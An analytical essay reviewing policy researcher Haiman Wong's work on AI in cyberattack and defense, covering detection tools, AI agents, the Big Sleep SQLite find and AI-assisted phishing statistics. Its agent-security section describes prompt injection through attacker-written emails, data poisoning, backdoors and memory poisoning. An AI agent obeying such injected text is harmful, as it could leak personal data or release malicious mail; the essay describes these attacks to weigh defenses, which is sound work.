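# Haiman Wong on AI in Cyberattack and Cyber Defense

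## The 2024 articles: what AI offers defenders and what it risks

Haiman Wong is a policy researcher who wrote about cybersecurity and emerging technology at the R Street Institute, a think tank in Washington, D.C., from November 2023 until 2026. Between 2021 and 2023, Wong worked at the bank Northern Trust, first as a threat intelligence analyst who briefed executives on criminal and state-backed hackers, then as a data scientist who used language-processing software to turn more than 1.5 million security logs into material for automated incident response. The R Street Institute (2025) calls itself nonpartisan and says it focuses on promoting free markets, and it generally wants light regulation of industry. In several years of writing, Wong has argued that AI strengthens attackers but also gives defenders speed and scale, and that policy should weigh both.

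The R Street Institute started its Cybersecurity-Artificial Intelligence Working Group in September 2023, and the group's discussions led to seven short articles, published between January and May 2024. The institute announced fifteen members, including three of its own staff, several congressional aides, a retired general, and employees of Google and Palo Alto Networks, which both sell security products. Wong had not yet joined the institute and was not on that list, but later co-led the group. It is hard to tell who wrote each article. The group's page lists titles and months without authors, the articles use "we", and at least one of them is cited as "Wong et al." Wong's own list of selected publications starts in 2025. It seems safest to treat the 2024 series as the group's position, which Wong helped to form and then developed under Wong's own name.

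### One attack, seen from both sides

A single ordinary intrusion can illustrate most of the vocabulary. *Achieving Real-Time Cyber Defense* (Sharp, Gillespie and colleagues, 2025), a piece for the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, opens with one. An executive receives an email with a malicious PDF attached. The email seems to come from a trusted contact, though the address is unfamiliar. This is phishing, an attempt to obtain money, information or access through a fraudulent message. Because the attacker wrote it for one reader, it is also spear phishing. Both are forms of social engineering, which means manipulating a person rather than breaking into a machine.

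Suppose the executive in that story opens the file instead of forwarding the email to the security team. The file carries an exploit, code that takes advantage of a vulnerability, in this case a flaw in the program that displays PDFs. If the program's maker knows of the flaw, it has probably released an update that repairs it (a patch), and the attack works only because nobody installed it. A flaw the maker does not know about is called a zero-day and has no patch. The exploit installs malware, which contacts a server the attacker controls. The attacker then uses the executive's access to reach other machines, find the customer database and copy it out.

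AI helps the attacker most obviously at the start. The World Economic Forum's *AI and cybersecurity* (2024) describes language models that improve spear phishing and reduce the technical knowledge a criminal needs. An attacker can also add a deepfake, such as a phone call that imitates the trusted contact's voice. But the defender has several chances to stop the attack, and AI can help with each. A filter can check the email before anyone reads it. Software on the laptop can detect the PDF reader launching a program it doesn't normally launch. A network monitor can detect the connection to the strange server, and another tool can block the outgoing data.

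### Five uses for defenders

The R Street Institute published the first article in the group, *The Transformative Role of AI in Cybersecurity: Understanding Current Applications and Benefits*, in January 2024. The article describes five areas in which AI had already improved security work.

The first area is detection and response, where software scans emails and files for signs of attack, then blocks an address or cuts an infected laptop off from the network. The second is vulnerability management, where AI tools check code for flaws and suggest safer code to developers. The third is red-teaming, which means attacking one's own organization to find the weak points before someone else does. Language models can draft the phishing emails for such an exercise, and red teams can also test the models themselves, using deceptive prompts to see what leaks. The fourth is support for analysts, who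 are scarce and often burned out. AI can take over routine patching, read news and research for word of new threats, and make training more realistic. The fifth is data protection. In the group's example, a tool that has learned an employee's habits could detect when that normally cautious person suddenly tries to send large volumes of data outside the company.

That example depends on a limit of older tools that matters for all five. These tools match signatures. A researcher who finds malware adds something distinctive about it, such as a sequence of bytes, to a list, and the tool compares every new file with that list. This is fast and produces few false alarms, but Deloitte's *Entering the era of generative AI-enabled security* points out that rules like these find only known attacks.

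In detection by learned behavior, software records what each user and machine normally does (login times, the servers a laptop contacts, how much data leaves in a day), builds a statistical model of that behavior, and scores each new event by how far it departs from the model. It raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. This method can flag an attack that has never been seen before, but unusual behavior is often innocent. Deloitte's *Cyber AI* notes that when employees moved to working from home, they logged in from odd places at odd hours, which made anomalies harder to distinguish from normal activity.

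Suppose a company logs a million events a day, and ten of them belong to an intrusion. A detector that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags only one in a thousand harmless events will raise about 1,000 false alarms a day, so fewer than one alert in a hundred will be real. An analyst or another program then has to sort through them.

A third method trains a model on large collections of malicious and harmless files until it can classify new ones. The group credited this method with success against zero-days. That claim is fair if it means the model recognizes a malicious file with a new exploit because the file resembles earlier malware. But recognizing the file is different from finding the flaw in the software, and the article conflates the two.

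The first article includes no measurements of how well these tools work. Its examples are mostly hypothetical, such as a health care provider that might redact patient records automatically or a medical company that might analyze encrypted data. They adequately explain what a tool is for, but a policymaker can't learn from them how many attacks it stops.

### "From minutes to milliseconds"

The group's most quantitative claim in that article was that AI *could* lead to innovations such as compressing the time to analyze an incident "from minutes to milliseconds". A year later, in the R Street Institute's *Key Cybersecurity and AI Policy Priorities for Trump's Second Administration* (2025), Wong and Brandon Pugh, who directed the institute's cybersecurity team, made the stronger claim that AI "has already compressed" analysis time by that amount. A press account on the institute's site then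 quoted from the same passage and attributed it to both of them.

The 2025 explainer changes the tense of the 2024 article's phrase without justification. Neither piece names an experiment, product or data set behind the phrase, and the links in that part of the explainer include the institute's own 2024 series.

Milliseconds are believable for a trained model scoring a single email or file and a program blocking it. But analyzing an incident normally means working out how the attacker got in, which machines are affected and what data has gone. Companies that have timed this kind of work report much smaller gains. SoS-VO's *AI Assistance Cuts Alert Triage Times in Half*, a summary of an article that Reed (2023) wrote for IBM's own security site, reports that IBM's managed security service cut the average time to triage an alert (decide whether it deserves attention) by 55% in its first year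 with AI, and automated more than 70% of alert closures. Binary Defense's *NightBeacon*, a page about the security firm's own AI product, reports that the time to summarize an incident falls from 20–30 minutes to 10–15, and the average time to resolve one from 4–6 hours to 2.8–4.2.

Both companies sell the tools they measured, so any bias in the figures probably favors the tools. Even at face value, a 55% cut makes triage only a little over twice as fast, whereas going from one minute to ten milliseconds would make it 6,000 times as fast. The 2024 sentence was defensible as a loose forecast, but the 2025 sentence is unsupported as a claim about incident analysis in general.

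### The forecasts

The R Street Institute's second January article (2024), which shares the first one's main title but has the subtitle *Anticipating and Preparing for Future Applications and Benefits*, describes uses of AI that the group expected to emerge. With self-healing systems, a cloud server could discover a flaw in its own software, install a patch and reroute traffic without interrupting service. Autonomous response software would notice the beginning of a ransomware attack, isolate that part of the network and start recovery without waiting for a person. Predictive threat intelligence would infer future threats from past malware. Companies could rehearse thousands of attacks on digital twins, which are virtual copies of systems such as power grids, and AI forensics could read terabytes of logs after a breach. The article also lists quantum machine learning.

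Autonomous response and faster forensics have arrived, at least in part. The first article had already described AI tools that isolate infected devices, though the second, in the same month, said that current defenses generally still needed a human for such steps. By May 2026, the World Economic Forum's *Empowering Defenders* (2026), written with the consultancy KPMG, listed AI-orchestrated incident response and AI-supported recovery among present-day uses. IDM's *WEF Report Maps AI's Role in Cybersecurity*, citing it, reports that organizations using AI extensively contain a breach about 80 days sooner and pay $1.9 million less for it. Because this compares different organizations, the gap may reflect larger security budgets and better staff at those that buy a lot of AI.

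Self-healing is further off. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Warns AI-Enabled Cyberthreats Outpacing Defenses in New Report* relates that in March 2026 Booz Allen was still describing security teams that take days to deal with an incident and weeks to roll out patches. Booz Allen sells cyber defense, so it has reason to present the gap between threats and defenses as wide. But *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, also suggests that self-healing is not yet normal, since it urges every organization to put in place AI defenses that watch for vulnerabilities and quickly repair them.

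The evidence on predictive threat intelligence is less clear. In Scoop's *New Report Shows How AI Gives Cybersecurity Competitive Advantage*, KPMG reports a 25% gain in the efficiency of its threat intelligence work, but that doesn't show that AI can foresee attacks. Wong and Pugh still described prediction as something AI "promises" in January 2025. The ability to find unknown flaws seems to be coming instead from general-purpose models that can identify vulnerabilities directly, and CSIS expects attackers to have such models soon.

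The benefits of quantum machine learning are still predictions. The group wrote in the present tense that a quantum computer can sift network logs in seconds, but named no machine that had done so. Ordinary data must first be loaded into the quantum computer, and that step alone can take as much time as the computer saves.

In May 2024, R Street Institute's *Assessing the Current State of AI-Cybersecurity Governance* predicted that autonomous AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over several steps with little human input, would arrive "in the next decade". They arrived sooner, and Wong published a study of them in 2025.

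The second article also has the series' most concrete statistic, a forecast that the market for AI-based security products will grow from $15 billion in 2021 to around $135 billion by 2030. The figures probably come from a press release, Acumen Research and Consulting's *Artificial Intelligence in Cybersecurity Market Size to Reach USD 133.8 Billion* (2022), which gives $14.9 billion for 2021 and $133.8 billion for 2030. The release is meant to sell a report, with links for ordering a copy, and it is careless. It puts the cost of cybercrime to organizations at $2.9 million a minute and the cost of data breaches to major corporations at $25 a minute. It also counts antivirus software and firewalls among the market's applications and the memory-chip maker Micron among its key companies.

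Other firms made very different forecasts. Vantage Market Research expected $22.5 billion by 2030, according to Global Relay's *Global AI in security market tipped to grow by $15bn by 2030*. Grand View Research expected $93.75 billion, in a report advertised by Global Information's *AI In Cybersecurity Market Size, Share & Trends Analysis*. A more recent estimate, in Morningstar's *Cybersecurity Landscape Report 2026* (2026), is $60 billion. The highest of these numbers is about six times the lowest, which suggests that the firms are not counting the same things.

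Organizations spent about $200 billion on all cybersecurity products and services in 2024, according to McKinsey's *The cybersecurity provider’s next opportunity*, which forecasts growth of 12.4% a year to 2027. If that rate held until 2030, total spending would be about $400 billion, and Acumen's figure would be a third of it. That is possible, especially if every product that uses some machine learning counts as AI. But the figure is a poor reason to prepare for AI in security, which is how the group used it. Even a correct sales forecast would show only that people expect to buy these tools, and they might be buying them because attacks are getting worse.

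### Five kinds of risk

In February 2024 the group turned to the other side of the scale. R Street Institute's *Harnessing AI’s Potential*, with the subtitle *Examining the Landscape of AI Risks*, sorts the dangers into five categories:

- **Data misuse and privacy violations**, such as a chatbot company that trains new models on users' conversations without consent.
- **Responsible AI issues**, which include biased results, harmful content and deepfakes.
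- **Security exploitations**, both the traditional kind (malware, phishing, careless handling of passwords) and attacks on AI systems themselves, such as prompts that trick a model into revealing its training data.
- **Unintended technical misuses**, such as an employee who pastes a confidential strategy into a chatbot.
- **AI safety harms**, meaning the use of AI as a weapon and "rogue" systems that escape human control.

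The group put AI-enhanced phishing under security, deepfakes in the same category as a drugstore chain's allegedly discriminatory facial recognition, and cyberattacks by amateurs with AI tools under AI safety. Yet a criminal can use phishing and deepfakes in the same fraud, by sending a false invoice and then phoning in the chief executive's voice. The group acknowledged that deepfakes help criminals with social engineering and that all five of its categories overlap.

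Half of Wong's argument is that AI helps attackers, but this help has no risk category of its own. It is spread across three categories, and much of the rest concerns AI systems that fail or are attacked. The categories work as a checklist, but they do not rank the risks by likelihood or severity, which makes it difficult to weigh the risks against the five benefits.

### Risk tolerance, licensing and liability

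In *Balancing Risk and Reward*, published by the R Street Institute in April 2024, the group proposed using risk tolerance to weigh AI's benefits against its risks. Under this approach, an organization or government decides which risks it will accept in return for AI's benefits, who makes that decision, and how to assess each risk before accepting or reducing it. The group liked this approach partly because it lets people ask whether regulation is needed when guidance or an awareness campaign might be enough. It also praised the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, largely because the framework is voluntary and adaptable.

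The group was less enthusiastic about three proposals for changing the law. The first, licensing, would require companies to get a government license for high-risk applications, test their models, disclose harmful incidents and admit outside auditors. The group agreed that this could improve oversight, but feared delay and compliance costs that small firms would struggle to bear. The second, company liability, would hold developers responsible for harm their systems cause and harm other people inflict with them. The group agreed that liability encourages caution and compensates victims, but also reported critics' concern that hasty rules would stifle development and invite lawsuits for profit. The third, tiered liability, would set heavier duties for a medical diagnosis system than for an advertising tool. The group objected to its ambiguity, the risk of uneven enforcement and the advantage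 it would give large companies.

These are reasonable worries, especially the one about licensing, because criminals will not apply for a license and a slow approval process would hold up only the defenders. But the group put no figures on the costs it feared. It also did not fully address the strongest argument for liability, which is about who bears the loss. A bank that tolerates some risk to its own systems bears the loss if it judges badly, whereas a company that sells a voice-cloning tool and tolerates some fraud is accepting a risk on behalf of strangers. Risk tolerance works well as a discipline for the bank, but the company needs something that makes it take other people's losses into account, and a voluntary framework does not do that.

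The law can also be more selective than the April article suggests. A month later, the group reported in R Street Institute's *Advancing AI Security Through Strategic Governance* that Colorado's new AI act put duties on systems that make consequential decisions about consumers but left cybersecurity and fraud prevention out of the high-risk class.

Wong and Pugh returned to risk tolerance in their January 2025 recommendations. They asked NIST to set risk-tolerance parameters for federal bodies but did not propose what those should be. They also warned against rules that would accidentally restrict AI in cybersecurity.

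## 2025: AI agents as security tools and as new weak points

In January 2025, Wong and Pugh set out the argument more explicitly than the working group had, in the explainer that the R Street Institute addressed to the incoming Trump administration and Congress. It has four steps:

1. Attackers use AI, and they are "unbound by ethical or regulatory constraints".
2. Defenders gain from AI as well, through faster analysis and, perhaps, warning of new threats.
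3. Broad restrictions on AI would therefore burden defenders more than attackers.
4. So policymakers should distinguish "exaggerated fears" from "genuine risks" and avoid limiting AI's defensive uses by accident.

In January, Wong and Pugh did not state the third step of their argument, but the fourth doesn't follow without it. They came closest to stating it in March 2025, in the R Street Institute's comments on the administration's planned AI Action Plan. They wrote that adversaries would misuse AI whatever the United States restricted at home, and that "overly broad restrictions could weaken security rather than enhance it".

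### Which restrictions burden whom

Two of their examples, anomaly-detection software and legal uncertainty, support the third step. A rule meant to keep risky AI out of critical infrastructure could also block anomaly-detection software without hindering attackers. Wong and Pugh asked NIST and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to define what researchers may do when they use AI to probe systems for weaknesses. Researchers who fear a lawsuit may avoid testing systems that criminals will probe anyway. But neither document describes a rule that had either effect. The January explainer criticizes "some proposals" that limit defensive uses but names none.

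The argument is weaker when applied to rules about who may use a powerful model. As evidence of misuse, the March comments cite hackers from China, Iran, Russia and North Korea who used generative AI services to translate technical papers, get help with code and research ways to hide programs on a computer. Those hackers were customers, and a company that runs such a service can check who signs up, watch for misuse and close accounts. A law can require these steps, and an American AI company will generally obey it even though a North Korean hacker won't.

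Attackers who lose access to a hosted model can turn to an open one, whose weights (the numbers it learned in training) anyone can download and run. The effect of restricting closed models therefore probably depends mainly on how much less capable the open ones are. Wong (2025), in *Mapping the Open-Source AI Debate*, cites a November 2024 finding that the best open language models trailed closed ones by 5 to 22 months on average. With a gap like that, restricting the best closed models delays attackers by some months, during which defenders with access can look for flaws and patch them. If the gap closes, the restriction hardly delays attackers, and Wong's third step looks right.

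Wong accepts in that study that controlled access gives malicious actors fewer chances to use advanced tools, including for cyberattacks. She cites Meta's Llama models, which users had to apply for under a license that prohibits harmful uses. Llama is a weak example because attackers can ignore a license, and Meta can't take back a model that someone has already downloaded. One of the study's own footnotes cites a news report that criminals were using Llama 2. Wong also proposes guardrails that learn to block harmful requests, but someone who has the model's weights can often remove those guardrails. Controlling access works much better when the company keeps the model on its own servers.

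Wong's main example of the danger of openness is the ShadowRay campaign of March 2024. A vulnerability in Ray, an open-source framework for running AI software, exposed thousands of companies to attackers who could steal credentials, take over servers and corrupt models. Closed software has such flaws too, and Wong notes that they may go unnoticed longer because fewer people inspect the code. ShadowRay is a good reason to secure AI servers, but weak evidence on whether publishing a capable model helps attackers.

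By July 2025 Wong had come out in favor of open models, welcoming the administration's support for them in the R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America’s AI Action Plan* and calling them "national security imperatives". The main reason was competition with China, whose companies were also publishing capable models. Those models matter for defense too, because attackers can download them whatever American companies do. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Statement on President Trump’s AI Action Plan and Related Executive Orders* raises the opposite worry, that openly shared American models would reach Chinese labs and military bodies and undercut efforts to keep US capabilities from them.

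Restrictions can also be designed to favor defenders. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) proposes a standard framework for "differential access" to advanced AI cyber capabilities, which would presumably give vetted defenders more access than the public. Wong and Pugh's warning about "overly broad" restrictions is compatible with this proposal. Their warning is a strong argument against careless rules on where organizations may use AI, but a much weaker one against rules on who may use the strongest models.

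### What agents offer defenders

Wong next applied both halves of the argument to AI agents, working with Tiffany Saade, then a master's student at Stanford. In *The Rise of AI Agents*, Wong and Saade (2025) divide an agent into four parts. Perception takes in data, reasoning uses a language model to interpret the data and plan, action carries out the plan through other software, and memory keeps what the agent may need later. Unlike early chatbots, which only answered questions, an agent could research a topic across several websites, write a report and email it.

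The study describes three benefits for defenders. The first is continuous monitoring of an organization's attack surface, all the places where an attacker might get in. Many companies scan for vulnerabilities on a schedule, which leaves gaps. An agent can keep mapping the network, spot exposed systems and suggest which patches matter most. The second is faster detection and response, including the automatic isolation and recovery that the working group had forecast in 2024. The third is help for overworked staff. Wong and Saade cite a worldwide shortage of more than 4 million security workers and a survey in which over 80% of respondents reported burnout.

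They are inconsistent about how independent these agents are. Under vulnerability management, they describe agents as "still largely supervised by human analysts", but under detection and response, they say agents can act "without direct human oversight". The difference matters because requiring a person to approve each step removes much of the speed, while an agent that needs no approval can do more damage.

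### One phishing alert, four layers

Suppose an employee receives an odd invoice and reports it as phishing. Without an agent, the report waits in a queue until an analyst checks the sender, looks for other recipients and decides what to do. The analyst's work might take about ten minutes, and the email usually turns out to be harmless.

**Perception.** The agent collects the email, the sender's address, the list of other recipients and recent logins, so the analyst doesn't have to open several programs. Wong and Saade worry most about corrupted data at this stage. An attacker might alter an input slightly so that the model misreads it, or tamper with training data so that a hidden trigger makes the model misbehave later (a backdoor). An agent built on someone else's model can inherit its backdoor. The study treats both attacks as data poisoning, but they need different defenses. A company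 guards against the backdoor by vetting the model's supplier, and against the altered email by limiting what any single email can make the agent do.

**Reasoning.** The model detects that the bank details differ from those on last month's invoice, flags the email as probably fraudulent and plans the next steps. At this layer the study lists flaws in the underlying AI software, such as the roughly 100 malicious models that researchers found on the sharing platform Hugging Face in early 2024. Attackers can also query a model repeatedly to copy it or to find where its classifications change, which could show them what kind of invoice gets through. The agent may also mistake a real attack for a harmless email and close the report, in which case an analyst may never look at it.

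**Action.** The agent deletes the invoice from other inboxes, blocks the sender and disconnects the laptop of a colleague who opened the attachment. The agent helps most here because the attack has less time to spread. The main risk is prompt injection, in which the agent follows instructions contained in text it reads. An agent that handles phishing routinely reads text written by attackers. If it has wide permissions, a successful injection could make it leak personal data or release an email it should have blocked. Wong and Saade place prompt injection at the action layer, where the harm happens, but the hostile text enters through perception, so a defense only at the action layer starts late. They also warn of privilege escalation, where an attacker gains more access than the system should allow. Palo Alto Networks researchers found two vulnerabilities in Google's Vertex AI platform that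 could have made this possible. An agent could also cause harm by mistake, without any attacker, for example by disconnecting the payroll server on payday.

**Memory.** The agent records its verdict, so it can check the next invoice from that sender in seconds. Wong and Saade warn that attackers may tamper with these records and that an agent may keep personal data it should have deleted. Their best point is that the four layers affect one another. If the agent wrongly cleared the first invoice and remembers the sender as trustworthy, it is more likely to clear the second, and each further mistake seems to confirm the earlier one. An agent may also repeat a mistake across the whole company, whereas a tired analyst's mistake usually affects one email.

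### The SQLite zero-day

The study's main example of an AI agent used for defense is Google's Big Sleep. In late 2024, Google's security research team, Project Zero, and its AI lab, DeepMind, announced that the agent had found a zero-day in SQLite, a widely used database engine. Wong and Saade took the example from a *Forbes* article and wrote that Google "claimed" a world first. The team's own account (Google Project Zero, 2024) is more modest and more informative.

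The researchers collected recent changes to SQLite's code and removed the trivial ones by hand. They then gave the agent a change with its description and asked it to look for related problems that the change might have left unfixed. Attackers often find new flaws by looking for ones similar to old flaws, and the team thought this task suited language models because it gives them a concrete place to start. The agent ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, and could browse the source code and run the program in a debugger.

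In the successful run, the agent formed a theory about code that handles search conditions and tried to adapt an existing test. The test failed because it needed a component missing from the agent's setup. The agent searched the code for a built-in substitute and wrote a new test that crashed the program, but the crash came from a slightly different bug than the one it was looking for. SQLite has a field that normally holds a column's number but uses −1 as a special value. One function did not handle the −1, and in a normal build it could write data just outside the memory set aside for it. An attacker could probably have exploited that. The researchers reported the flaw in early October, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before it reached an official release, so no users were exposed.

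SQLite's developers and others had fuzzed the software for years, which means they fed it huge numbers of varied inputs and watched for crashes. They missed this bug largely because their setups left out the relevant component or used an older version of the code. The researchers then tried a general fuzzer with the component included, and it still found nothing in 150 CPU-hours, though they admitted that this fuzzer suits database queries badly. They called their results "highly experimental" and thought a fuzzer built for the target would probably find vulnerabilities at least as well as the agent. Wong and Saade mention neither the comparison with fuzzing nor the researchers' caveats.

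This case shows that an agent with good tools and a human-chosen starting point can find a serious flaw in well-tested software. A single case can't show how often this works, and Google Project Zero doesn't report how many changes the agent examined, how many false leads it followed or what the work cost. Later evidence suggests that the result was not a fluke. In November 2024, Google (2024) announced a vulnerability in the encryption library OpenSSL that it had found by another method, using language models to write the small programs that a fuzzer needs to reach a piece of code. By March 2026, organizations were using agents to search for unknown vulnerabilities in widely used open-source projects, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), a filing by an AI industry body.

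The case also shows that such an agent favors defense before code is released. Developers can then run it on code that nobody else has seen, and Project Zero argued that this leaves attackers no chance to compete. After release, attackers can run an agent on the same code, and defenders have to find the flaw, fix it and get every user to install the patch. SQLite's same-day fix solved the problem only because no user had an affected release installed.

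### Measurements and product descriptions

Apart from the SQLite case, the study's evidence for the benefits of agents is mostly trade journalism and companies' accounts of their own products. The most striking numbers, both from one *VentureBeat* article, are that security teams with AI assistants improved false-positive rates by "up to 70 percent" and saved more than 40 hours of manual sorting a week. At ten minutes an alert, 40 hours is 240 alerts, which is plausible for a large team. But "up to" gives the best result, not the typical one, and Wong and Saade don't say how many teams took part or how anyone measured the gain. They cite Microsoft, Simbian and Dropzone AI as proof that agents can already detect and contain intrusions, linking to news of product launches and to Dropzone's own website. These sources establish little beyond the products' existence.

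Wong and Saade write that agents are increasingly able to find exposed systems and rank patches, and support this with an article titled "AI agents can find and exploit known vulnerabilities, study shows". An agent that can exploit a known flaw may well help a defender decide what to patch first, but it also helps an attacker reach companies that haven't patched. Wong and Saade count the finding only as a benefit.

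The evidence for the risks is stronger. The study cites academic papers in which researchers fooled image classifiers with tiny changes, planted backdoors in models and poisoned agents' memories. It also cites NIST's tests of how easily an attacker can hijack an agent, though some of its other sources on risk are again companies that sell protection. The experiments show that these attacks can work, but not how often a company should expect them. So the study gives fairly good reasons to believe in both the benefits and the dangers of agents, but no way to work out which is larger.

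### The remedies

In their policy proposals, Wong and Saade leave most decisions to industry. They want voluntary guidelines for each sector on when an agent may act alone, when a person must oversee it and who is responsible if it fails. They also want CISA to help companies share anonymized reports of incidents and test results, and Congress to fund research on agent security. Their argument for public money is convincing. They point out that risks such as memory poisoning affect many companies' products and often have no clear owner, so each company has reason to leave the research to someone else. But that incentive also weakens the case for purely voluntary guidelines.

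The technical proposals vary in maturity. An investigator could use agent identifiers, which work like serial numbers, and logs of an agent's data, reasoning and actions to trace why the phishing agent trusted a false invoice. Moving target defense keeps changing details such as network addresses so that attackers can't rely on what they learned earlier. Wong and Saade also recommend tools that detect hallucinations, which are false statements a model makes confidently, before the agent acts on them. They write that these tools are "already proving successful" at exposing corrupted memories, but the only source they cite is an article by IBM, which sells AI systems.

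Their advice to organizations is the most useful part. A company should give each agent a narrow task and only the permissions it needs, try it first in an isolated environment, test it with deliberate attacks, and keep a way to undo what it does. The phishing agent, for example, could be allowed to quarantine an email by itself, because that is easy to reverse, but have to ask a person before disconnecting a server. The company would keep most of the agent's speed on routine alerts and accept a delay where a mistake would do more damage. The 2024 articles did not make risk tolerance this concrete.

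Several of these proposals resemble what the government did next, though nothing indicates that the study caused it. In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the government called for a center where operators of critical infrastructure could share information about AI threats, and told CISA to update its incident response guides. Wong praised both steps. In January 2026, NIST (2026) asked for advice on agent security, including ways to limit and monitor an agent's access, to inform voluntary guidelines. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* that respondents widely agreed that agents bring new security threats and that these threats are holding back adoption. Most also thought that established cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting, which is close to what Wong and Saade had written.

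## 2025 and early 2026: phishing, deepfakes and fraud

After the study of agents, Wong moved from writing about attacks on computer networks to writing about attacks on ordinary people. In October 2025, Wong and Caroline Melear, a colleague at the R Street Institute, wrote *Protecting Americans from Fraudsters and Scammers in the Age of AI*, a short article for the institute on how AI helps both scammers and the people trying to stop them. Wong's longer essay *I've Been Scammed, Now What?* appeared in the journal *American Affairs* in February 2026. In March, Wong and the heads of two other organizations asked Congress to help its staff defend themselves against phishing.

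### Why fraud grew

Wong begins the essay with Manny Guerrero, a Vietnam veteran in Las Vegas who lost $180,000 to a scam. A caller who claimed to be from the sweepstakes company Publishers Clearing House told him that he had won $3.5 million and a new BMW, but had to pay the taxes first. Guerrero had been ordering from the company since his wife's death, hoping to win. He wrote checks and wired money, as much as $40,000 at a time. He told nobody because he wanted to surprise his daughters, who found out when an FBI agent called them.

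Wong doesn't attribute this fraud to AI, and the scammer could have carried it out without AI, using only a phone and a script on a victim who already hoped to win.

Wong argues that fraud has grown because it has become easier to commit. In the 1840s, a New Yorker named William Thompson asked strangers whether they had enough "confidence" in him to lend him their watches, which gave English the term "con man". Thompson had to approach each victim in person, and most refused. Once banking and shopping moved online, a scammer could reach millions of people with one email. Breached data, public records and commercial data brokers then let scammers choose their targets. Wong cites a marketing firm, Epsilon Data Management, that supplied scammers with data on more than 30 million Americans over nearly a decade. Most recently, AI has made convincing messages cheaper to produce.

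The FBI's loss figures fit this order of events. According to the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, victims' reported losses rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, more than doubling in the two years before ChatGPT became widely available. They doubled again to $20.9 billion by 2025, but that took three years. AI can't have started this growth, though it may have sustained it when it would otherwise have slowed.

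### What the figures count

Wong writes that 75 percent of American adults have experienced an online scam or attack. The survey Wong cites, the Pew Research Center's *Online Scams and Attacks in America Today*, puts the figure at 73%. Wong may have taken Pew's phrase "about three-quarters" literally. More importantly, Pew asked 9,397 adults in April 2025 whether any of six things had ever happened to them, and did not ask whether AI was involved. The most common, at 48%, was a fraudulent charge on a credit or debit card. Only 32% had experienced any of the six in the past year, and 21% had ever lost money.

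The essay's second figure is 147,127 complaints to the FBI from people over sixty in 2024, up 46% on the year before. CyberScoop reported the same numbers. Wong calls these "fraud complaints", but the count includes other internet crime. Axios' *Scammers stole $16.6 billion from victims last year* (2025) lists extortion and personal data breaches among this age group's most common complaints. The group's total rose again in 2025, to 201,266.

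Wong describes older Americans as a favorite target. Pew found, however, that people 65 and over were somewhat less likely than younger adults to have experienced a scam, and less likely to have lost money to one (15%, compared with about a quarter of those under 30). When older people do lose money, they tend to lose more, probably because they have more savings to take. In the FBI's 2025 figures, losses average about $38,000 per complaint for people 60 and over and $5,000 for people in their twenties.

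The third figure is $2.6 billion, which Americans supposedly lost in 2022 to scams like those run from compounds in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos. Wong attributes it to the FBI but takes it from a Council on Foreign Relations article. It seems to refer to cryptocurrency investment fraud, in which scammers persuade people to put money into fake trading platforms. The FBI says criminal groups in Southeast Asia run most of this fraud, using trafficked workers, and puts the losses for 2025 at $7.2 billion. If the two figures measure the same crime, losses nearly tripled in three years.

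Wong's three figures measure fraud or cybercrime in general, and none isolates AI's part. The FBI first published a separate count of AI-related complaints for 2025, after Wong's essay appeared. It counted 22,364 complaints (2.2% of the total) and $893 million in losses (4.3% of the total). The FBI warned that these numbers may be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. They probably are, since people usually can't tell whether AI wrote a fluent email they receive, though some victims may wrongly blame AI.

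The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. Investment scams, which cause large losses with or without AI, made up $632 million of the AI-related losses, so the higher average doesn't show that AI doubles what a scammer can take.

### What AI adds to a phishing email

Experiments can measure things that complaint forms miss, such as how often people click on phishing emails. The best-known figures come from Microsoft's annual security report (2025), which gives click rates of 54% for AI-automated phishing emails and 12% for "standard attempts", a 4.5-fold difference. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* presents this as a Microsoft finding about AI-written and traditionally written phishing. But Microsoft's web summary of the report describes AI-driven phishing as three times more effective.

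The rates behind Microsoft's 4.5 figure match those of an experiment that Microsoft cites two sentences later for another claim. The figure did not come from monitoring its customers' inboxes. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) recruited 101 people, mostly through flyers and mailing lists at universities, and offered each a $5 gift card or donation. The participants gave their affiliation and field, and agreed to receive targeted marketing emails. The researchers then randomly assigned them to four groups of about 25.

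The control group received a piece of ordinary spam, which the researchers had toned down until email filters let it through. The second group received an email by human experts, an invitation to join a research project that would suit almost any student. For the third group, an AI tool searched the web for each person, wrote a profile, and composed and sent an individual email without help. The fourth group's emails came from the same tool, but a person could correct them first. The researchers counted how many people clicked the link. At the same rates, 1,000 messages of each kind would produce these results:

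| Type of email | Click rate | Clicks per 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted spam | 12% | 120 |
| Human experts | 54% | 540 |
| AI alone | 54% | 540 |
| AI with human corrections | 56% | 560 |

The AI-written emails got 420 more clicks than the spam, but no more than the emails written by experts. The 4.5-fold difference therefore mostly measures the gap between a good spear-phishing email and a bad generic one. It would be wrong to tell a company that already faces skilled human attackers that AI makes its employees 4.5 times as likely to click.

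The groups were also small. Only about three people clicked on the spam, so by a standard calculation the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 14. The participants expected mail related to their interests, which probably raised the rates for the tailored emails. But only 60 of the 101 showed any sign of activity, so the rates among people who read the emails may have been higher.

The methods differ much more clearly in labor and cost than in click rates. When the researchers did the AI tool's work by hand for four targets, they spent about 34 minutes on each, mostly finding information. At that pace, one person would need 14 working weeks to produce 1,000 personalized emails. The AI tool cost about four cents an email, or $40 for 1,000. The human experts avoided most of that labor by sending all 25 people the same message, but the researchers doubt that this would work on a larger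 and more varied group. These results, from models that are now two years old, are good evidence for Wong's claim that AI lowered the cost of convincing messages.

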